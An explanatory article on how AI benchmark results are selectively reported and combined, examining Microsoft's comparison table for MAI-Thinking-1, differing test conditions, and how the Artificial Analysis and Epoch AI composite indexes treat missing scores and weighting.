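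Missing scores can put the wrong model first. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 averages 77.6 over its eight scores, and GPT-5.4 averages 75.2 over its three. Ranking by these averages would put MAI-Thinking-1 first, but GPT-5.4 beats it on all three tests they share, by an average of 14.2 points. GPT-5.4's average is lower only because its three published scores are on hard tests. MAI-Thinking-1 averaged 87.5 on the other five, so they were easier, at least for that model. GPT-5.4 would need to average only 79 on those five to match MAI-Thinking-1 overall.

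These gaps exist because the rivals chose which results to report, and at least one has an innocent explanation. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), before releasing GPT-5.4 in March. Several AIME 2025 scores are missing because developers moved to newer questions. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2.6, reported results from the 2026 competition instead.

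Microsoft could have filled the gaps by testing the rivals itself, as it did with one of them for another set of 14 results. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the highest reasoning effort, explaining that not all laboratories publish official results for those tests. MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher on four, the same on three and lower on seven. Microsoft AI called the two models comparable across most of these benchmarks, which is fair. MAI-Thinking-1's average was 0.2 points higher, but only because it led by 19 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Leaving out that result would have put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead by an average of 1.2 points.

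#### Rivals and versions left out

The main table has no Google model, although Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Lushbinary, a technology company that compares models on its blog, reports a GPQA Diamond score of 94.3% for Gemini, which is higher than any score in Microsoft's table.

Some of the rival models in the table were also out of date when Microsoft announced its model on 2 June. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's flagship from April, but the table has GPT-5.4. The newest Anthropic model in the table is Opus 4.6, but *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used the release report for Opus 4.7 in May. The newsletter article *Microsoft strikes out on its own* noted that nobody had yet published a comparison with newer models.

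A technical report takes time to write, so a company can't include every model released in the previous few weeks. Including newer rivals wouldn't always have made Microsoft's model look worse. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 95.2% on AIME 2025, according to Lushbinary, slightly below Microsoft's 97.0%. Readers should still check the release dates of the rivals in any comparison table, because a model that "beats GPT" may have beaten a version that OpenAI has already replaced.

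#### Different test conditions

A score copied from another company's document reflects that company's tools, time limits and reasoning effort. Microsoft AI reported that it averaged four runs, which reduces the effect of luck, and gave its model very simple tools on the coding tests, which may have lowered the scores. On Terminal-Bench it ignored the usual time limits so that slow equipment wouldn't count against the model, which may have raised its score. MAI-Thinking-1 still had the lowest Terminal-Bench score of the eight models. That order is probably right for most of the rivals, but the exact gaps are uncertain.

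Readers often can't find the conditions under which rival models were tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) collected the limits on text, steps, time and attempts behind published scores. For SWE-bench Pro, it lists an output limit for GLM-5.1 but none of these limits for GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.6. Microsoft's table includes all three scores.

The number of attempts allowed can affect a score more than the choice of model does. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, its maker could report 60% by counting single attempts or about 97% by counting any success in four. Requiring repeated success lowers the score. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which agents' success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

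Two organisations can get different scores for the same model on the same test. Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for an early Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.2% with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. It found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of this is due to random variation between runs, which the threshold doesn't account for. But the gaps between leading models are often smaller than 5%, so a table of scores copied from different sources can easily put the models in the wrong order.

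Usually nobody can make even this check, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined.

#### How Microsoft summed up the table

An accurate table can still come with a selective summary. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, which is true, since the gap was 0.6 points. But Opus led by 7.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 19.4 on Terminal-Bench, and Microsoft's model scored lowest of the six models with a SWE-bench Pro result.

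The text description attached to the image of the table said that MAI-Thinking-1 had the highest scores on most benchmarks, when the model didn't lead on any of the eight. The error may have been due to carelessness, but it would have misled a blind reader who relied on the description.

### Whether an Arena rating can fill the gap

Microsoft also paid for a test that resembles Arena, which shows what votes alone would have suggested about the missing results. Surge AI supplied professional raters, who compared anonymous answers to 1,276 requests and could use a search engine to check facts. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of its comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied 6% and lost 45%. If ties count as half wins, that is a lead of about 14 Elo points.

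Microsoft wrote in its launch post that users preferred its model to Sonnet, and on another page that they rated the two at parity. Both descriptions are defensible, because the raters' average preference was only just outside the margin of error. But a reader couldn't have inferred from either one that Sonnet leads in the main table by 5.7 points on GPQA Diamond, 6.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 13.1 on Terminal-Bench. The raters liked Microsoft's model mainly for its concise answers and style, and found no clear difference in accuracy or completeness.

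These raters had training and time to check facts, yet their result was very different from the task scores, so ordinary votes are unlikely to match those scores more closely. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the raters judged everyday requests rather than software work.

The more strongly a rating correlates with the missing test among similar models, the more precisely it predicts the missing score. If the correlation is r, knowing the rating reduces the uncertainty to √(1 − r²) of its original size. For example, if similar models' scores on the missing test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a guess made without the rating has a margin of about ±20 points.

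| Correlation between rating and test | Margin of error after seeing the rating |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±9 points |
| 0.73 | ±13 |
| 0.2 | ±19 |

The middle figure is the overall correlation between votes and benchmarks in *RSI Arena*, which compared models of widely differing strength. Among models at the top of a leaderboard, the correlation may be closer to the figure in the last row, and a rating is then almost no help in estimating a missing score. A rating is a particularly poor substitute for a missing score in competition mathematics, where scores had no clear relation to votes in that study.

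Even a real score on one benchmark is only a rough guide to a model's score on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* used 34 models' SWE-bench Verified scores to predict their GPQA Diamond scores. The formula predicts 84.1% for MAI-Thinking-1, close to the 84.2% that Microsoft reported. But the margin of error for any one model is ±16.2 points, wider than the range of GPQA scores in Microsoft's table, so the close match was partly luck.

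### Reporting standards and legal duties

Publishing a list of planned tests before testing begins would remove much of the uncertainty in Dye's argument. Readers would know which results should exist, and a company that left one out would have to explain why. This practice, called preregistration, hardly exists for benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan in their records for 635 benchmarks, and the field was empty in every record.

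The Evaluation Card is a proposed standard record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. It shows which details are missing, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. It doesn't grade companies or require them to fill in every field. In the proposal's data, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both companies and independent testers had reported, the independent testers gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the companies gave none.

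Leaderboards could act before companies agree on a standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) suggests that leaderboards accept a file of test settings with each score and show which fields the submitter left blank. The paper also points out that a fully documented test can still be a bad one. And readers can't use such a file to learn about a test that the company ran but never submitted.

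Safety tests have more specific reporting standards, such as STREAM, which sets out what a company should report when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. In a broader review of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the main technical subjects, while fewer than half covered many of the subjects most important for safety.

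The law does little to make companies publish missing results. Truth-in-advertising rules forbid false or misleading figures, but they often let companies decide whether to publish a figure at all. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most powerful general-purpose models, requiring their makers to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and give it to regulators on request. But it doesn't require them to publish a benchmark table, so someone choosing between two models may never see those results.

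## How composite indexes handle missing results

A composite index needs a rule for missing scores, because few models have results on every test. Artificial Analysis avoids most of the problem by running all the tests in its Intelligence Index itself. Epoch AI accepts incomplete sets of scores and adjusts for how hard each test is. A company can therefore raise its model's score on Epoch AI's index by publishing only its best results, but this doesn't affect the tests Artificial Analysis runs.

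### Running every test

The Artificial Analysis index has nine parts. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 in October 2026, and version 5.0.1, in November, only regraded one of the tests.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% | 91 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 657 |
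| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 500 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 396 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 10% | 198 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at a command line | 15% | 210 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% | 200 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | 3,000 |
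| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard expert questions | 10% | 1,000 |

Most of the scores are percentages that enter the weighted average directly. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo score, so the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. An Elo of 1,000 becomes 0.25, or 25%, and another 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. The firm freezes this Elo when it adds a model to the index, so adding newer models doesn't change an older model's total.

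In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said private test sets made up 40% of the index, double the earlier share, and promised a further increase in version 5. That 40% consisted of AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt. In version 5, the private AutomationBench tasks bring the share to 45%, or 60% if the hidden tests that grade FrontierCode also count.

When the firm can't test a model properly, its response depends on the cause. If a connection still fails after 30 retries, staff review the affected questions, and the firm doesn't publish results that the failures have distorted. On some tests, though, the firm scores an error as zero.

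Models that can't read images lose points too. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images, which a text-only model has to answer from the text alone. If it gets them all wrong but would have got 40% right with the images, it loses about one point on the index. The penalty is reasonable for a buyer who needs a model that reads images, but it makes the index understate how well the model handles text.

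The firm sometimes shows an estimate while its own tests are pending. It's unclear how the firm calculates these estimates, so they deserve less trust than finished results.

Other models have no total at all. On 2 November 2026, 87 of the language model designs in Raschka's gallery had a matching page on the Artificial Analysis site. Only 15 of them had a total for version 5.0 of the index, although some of the others had one for the previous version. Many such gaps come from the testing firm's schedule, so they are a much weaker sign of a bad result than a gap in a company's own table.

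### Estimating capability from incomplete scores

Epoch AI's method assumes that most results will be missing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried it on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores, so about four in five were missing.

The formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

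Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve, but with an opponent in place of the benchmark. Epoch AI compares benchmarks to chess puzzles, which have Elo scores as players do.

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the index's benchmarks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

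| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of abilities.

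The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks to determine which benchmarks are harder. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 to set the scale. The intervals for other models show their positions relative to those two.

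Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model with 95% on six easy tests wouldn't qualify. Scores that close to the top measure capability poorly because small differences imply large changes in the index. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 95% to 97% implies a gain of more than 5 index points, compared with less than 1 for a rise from 50% to 52%. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the very high and very low ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmarks and got very similar results with other cut-offs.

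The formula treats capability as one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is wrong. They chose it to find out whether the simplest method would work, and it predicted most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

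### A model with three of five scores

Suppose models X and Z have results for five tests, and model Y has results for only the three easiest. All five tests have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are already known.

| Test | Difficulty | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 86% | 82% | 79% |
| 2 | 135 | 79% | 73% | 69% |
| 3 | 145 | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 155 | 33% | – | 23% |
| 5 | 165 | 15% | – | 10% |

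Y scores below X and above Z on every benchmark it has results for. Its overall rank depends on how the index handles the two missing results.

| Method | X | Y | Z | Y's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available scores | 54.0 | 68.3 | 45.2 | 1st |
| Missing scores count as zero | 54.0 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 3rd |
| Missing scores filled with the average of X and Z | 54.0 | 49.1 | 45.2 | 2nd |
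| Difficulty-adjusted estimate | 148 | 145 | 143 | 2nd |

The plain average puts Y first because Y has no scores on the hard tests, just as averaging Microsoft's table would put MAI-Thinking-1 ahead of GPT-5.4. Some sites do rank models this way. There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* averages whatever scores a model has on eight benchmarks and calls the result the "Intelligence Index", the same name Artificial Analysis uses. Grok 3 Think gets 85.8 from three scores and GPT 5.1 gets 85.5 from four, so GPT 5.1 ranks lower even though it scored higher on both benchmarks they share.

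Some composite indexes drop a missing component and spread its weight over the rest. This works only if the model would have done about as well on the missing component as on the others. For example, aidanvyas's combined ranking on GitHub gives Epoch AI's index up to 30% of the weight, and less when a model's uncertainty interval is wide. If a model has no score on that index, the ranking splits all the weight among the three other sources.

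Filling the gaps with other models' averages works well for Y because its capability is between X's and Z's, but it works badly for a model much stronger or weaker than the rest. A model with a capability of 165 should score 73% and 50% on tests 4 and 5, but this method would give it 28% and 12.5%. Its five-test average would then be about 64% instead of about 81%.

The difficulty-adjusted estimate uses each of Y's scores to work out its capability. Y's 50% on test 3 means its capability equals that test's difficulty, 145. By the formula, 82% on test 1 puts Y about 15 points above that test's difficulty of 130, and 73% on test 2 puts it about 10 points above that test's difficulty of 135. All three scores give a capability of about 145, so the formula predicts 27% and 12% on the missing tests. Epoch AI wouldn't list Y with only three scores, but the calculation is the same with four or more.

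#### When the missing scores were bad

Now suppose Y's maker did run tests 4 and 5, got 10% and 3%, and withheld the results. Y's average over all five tests would be 43.6, below Z's 45.2. With all five scores, the difficulty-adjusted method would also rank Y below Z, because it would estimate Y's capability at about 142, the value that gives the same total. Without the two withheld scores, it estimates 145 and ranks Y above Z.

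The adjustment corrects for the published tests being easy. But it assumes that Y would have done about as well on the missing tests as its other scores suggest, so it can't correct for a company hiding results because they fell below expectations.

Hidden results could also affect the estimates for other companies' models. If many makers publish their scores on a hard test only when their models did unusually well, the test looks easier than it is. A model whose maker publishes an ordinary score on that test then gets an estimate that is too low.

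Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick their scores and that relying on those alone could bias the index. To limit this, it runs benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. Even one such result can help a lot. If Epoch AI ran test 4 itself and got the same 10%, the estimate for Y would fall from 145 to about 143, most of the way to 142. How well this works for a real model depends on how many of its scores come from its maker and whether anyone has independently tested its weak areas.

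### What a total hides

An average depends on its weights, and no set of weights is right for everyone. With equal weights, Mistral Large 4 tied with the imaginary model that scored 26 in every category. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis weighted agent tasks (now called knowledge work) at 34%, coding at 24%, science at 24% and general questions at 18%. With those weights, Mistral's current scores would average 27.2, about one point ahead of the imaginary model. If a software company gave coding half the weight and split the rest equally, Mistral would average 23.7, more than two points behind.

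Artificial Analysis now publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights capabilities by how often real tasks in that field need them. Epoch AI's *Overview* points readers to separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. A hospital or a software team should probably look at these narrower scores before the general totals.

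A model's strengths show up where its actual benchmark scores are higher than the formula behind Epoch AI's index predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google on images and other media. An Anthropic model and a Google model could therefore have the same index score but be good at different things. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

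#### Scores that change when the model doesn't

Artificial Analysis used eight versions of its index between June and November 2026. Version 5.0, one of the largest changes, gave 30% of the weight to two tests new to the index, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and another 35% to revised versions of three older tests. The firm removed 30 of the physics test's 70 problems because seven leading models had solved each of them in all five attempts. Removing them makes the test better at separating strong models but also lowers their scores.

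The Substack writer datamager noticed that the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although the best models had improved. One version change had moved scores by about 30% on average. The writer called such resets a "necessary evil", since models keep reaching the top of the old tests, and built an alternative with the same kind of statistics that Epoch AI uses. This alternative keeps old models' published scores fixed and uses them to work out how hard each new test is. When datamager replayed four versions of the index this way, adding benchmarks didn't change any old score.

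Artificial Analysis now has its own difficulty-adjusted scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart. The Intelligence Index is still useful for comparing models on the current tests.

Epoch AI's scores change too, though usually by less. The index fits all its data together, so adding a model or benchmark can slightly shift the score of a model whose own results have not changed.

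### How other models and tests can change the order

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares benchmarks to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by their average score across tasks. Others use only the order of the models on each task, and rank each model by how often it beats other models.

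For rankings that use only the order, Zhang and Hardt applied a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With at least three tasks and three models, no such ranking can guarantee all of the following:

- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, whatever other models are present.

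Rankings by win rate fail the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are compared on nine tasks. From best to worst, the order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks; 2, 3, 1 on three; and 3, 1, 2 on two. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 pairwise wins each, and model 3 has 7.

Then a fourth model joins, losing to model 2 on all nine tasks but beating model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16 (the paper mistakenly prints 17). Model 2 is alone in first place, although the order of the first three models hasn't changed on any task. The same thing happened to models A and B in the earlier Arena example when C joined.

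Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters in practice on 11 benchmarks that use win rates. They took the top fifth of the models on each benchmark and searched for a set of weaker models that would disturb their order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the possible distance. But seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models and half the possible distance was only two places.

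Averages don't have this weakness, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But they are sensitive to how far apart the scores are on each task. Zhang and Hardt tested this by imagining that some of a task's correct answers were replaced with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models' scores on that task proportionally but keeps their order, which is like giving the task less weight.

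On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six varied tasks, the worst combination found reversed 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, a set of nine similar language tasks, the worst combination reversed only 11%. In general, the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the easier it was to change the overall order, with a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks compared.

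The 54% is close to a worst case, because the search could turn nearly all of a task into noise. When at least half of each task had to stay intact, the search reversed 13% of pairs, though one model could still move about 45 places. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Zhang and Hardt work, has also released its measuring tools as a software package, *BenchBench* (2024), and maintains a running comparison of benchmarks.

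The study didn't cover either of the main composite indexes. The Artificial Analysis index is an average, and its AA-Briefcase Elo is frozen so that new models don't change old totals. But the index deliberately combines varied tests, so its ranking probably depends more on its weights than GLUE's ranking does. A lead of one or two points deserves little confidence if a modest change in the weights would reverse it.

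### How independent the testers are

An outside tester's main advantage is that it decides what to test before it knows the results, and publishes the bad ones too. It can also give every model the same prompts, tools and time limits, which isn't possible when results are copied from several companies' documents. Epoch AI can do this only for the benchmarks it runs itself, because the outside results it collects may come from different set-ups.

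Testing everything is expensive, however. The Artificial Analysis index requires more than 6,000 attempts per model, and about 1,550 of these are tasks with many steps, up to 1,000 in the science test. Combining existing scores costs very little by comparison, and the fit in Ho and colleagues' study took a few seconds. This method can therefore cover more models and benchmarks, but it relies partly on what companies choose to publish.

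Testers also depend on companies for access. Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but only because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic also has an internal version of Epoch AI's index that adds many of its own benchmarks. Scores from the internal and public versions aren't comparable, so readers need to know which version a company is quoting.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led its index with 60 points in June 2026, when the public couldn't use the model. The highest-scoring model available to the public, Claude Opus 4.8, had 56. Nobody without special access could have repeated the test that put Fable 5 first.

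Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch AI's index, and two of the five researchers worked at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product to which it holds full rights. The data and code are largely open, so outsiders can check for favouritism more easily than they could with private votes. In their own ranking, Ho and colleagues placed OpenAI's GPT-5 first, ahead of Google's models.

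Artificial Analysis relies on companies to create some of its tests and to supply the AI models that judge answers. Zapier, Surge AI and Cognition, which all sell their own products or services, created tests that make up 25% of its index. OpenAI models are the only AI judges on tests that carry 45% of the weight, including GDP.pdf and FrontierCode. On the factual and expert questions, the judge compares each reply with a stored answer, which leaves little room for favouritism. There is more room on FrontierCode, where the judge applies a list of criteria to software, although automatic tests do part of the grading. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce this bias.

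Companies can also train their models for the particular tests in an index. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. If so, its index understates the gap between open and closed models. Private questions make such training harder but don't rule it out. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and a sample of AA-Briefcase, so companies can see what kind of tasks to train for. When it tests a closed model through the company's own service, it also sends the private questions to that company's computers.

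Replacing the tests regularly helps, but someone has to decide what the new ones should measure. In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while nobody has an equally clear method for creating meaningful tests for the best models. He also thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. Artificial Analysis faced this difficulty in 2026, when it held back changes to keep its index stable during several major launches. By September, it decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5 of the index and began replacing tests early.
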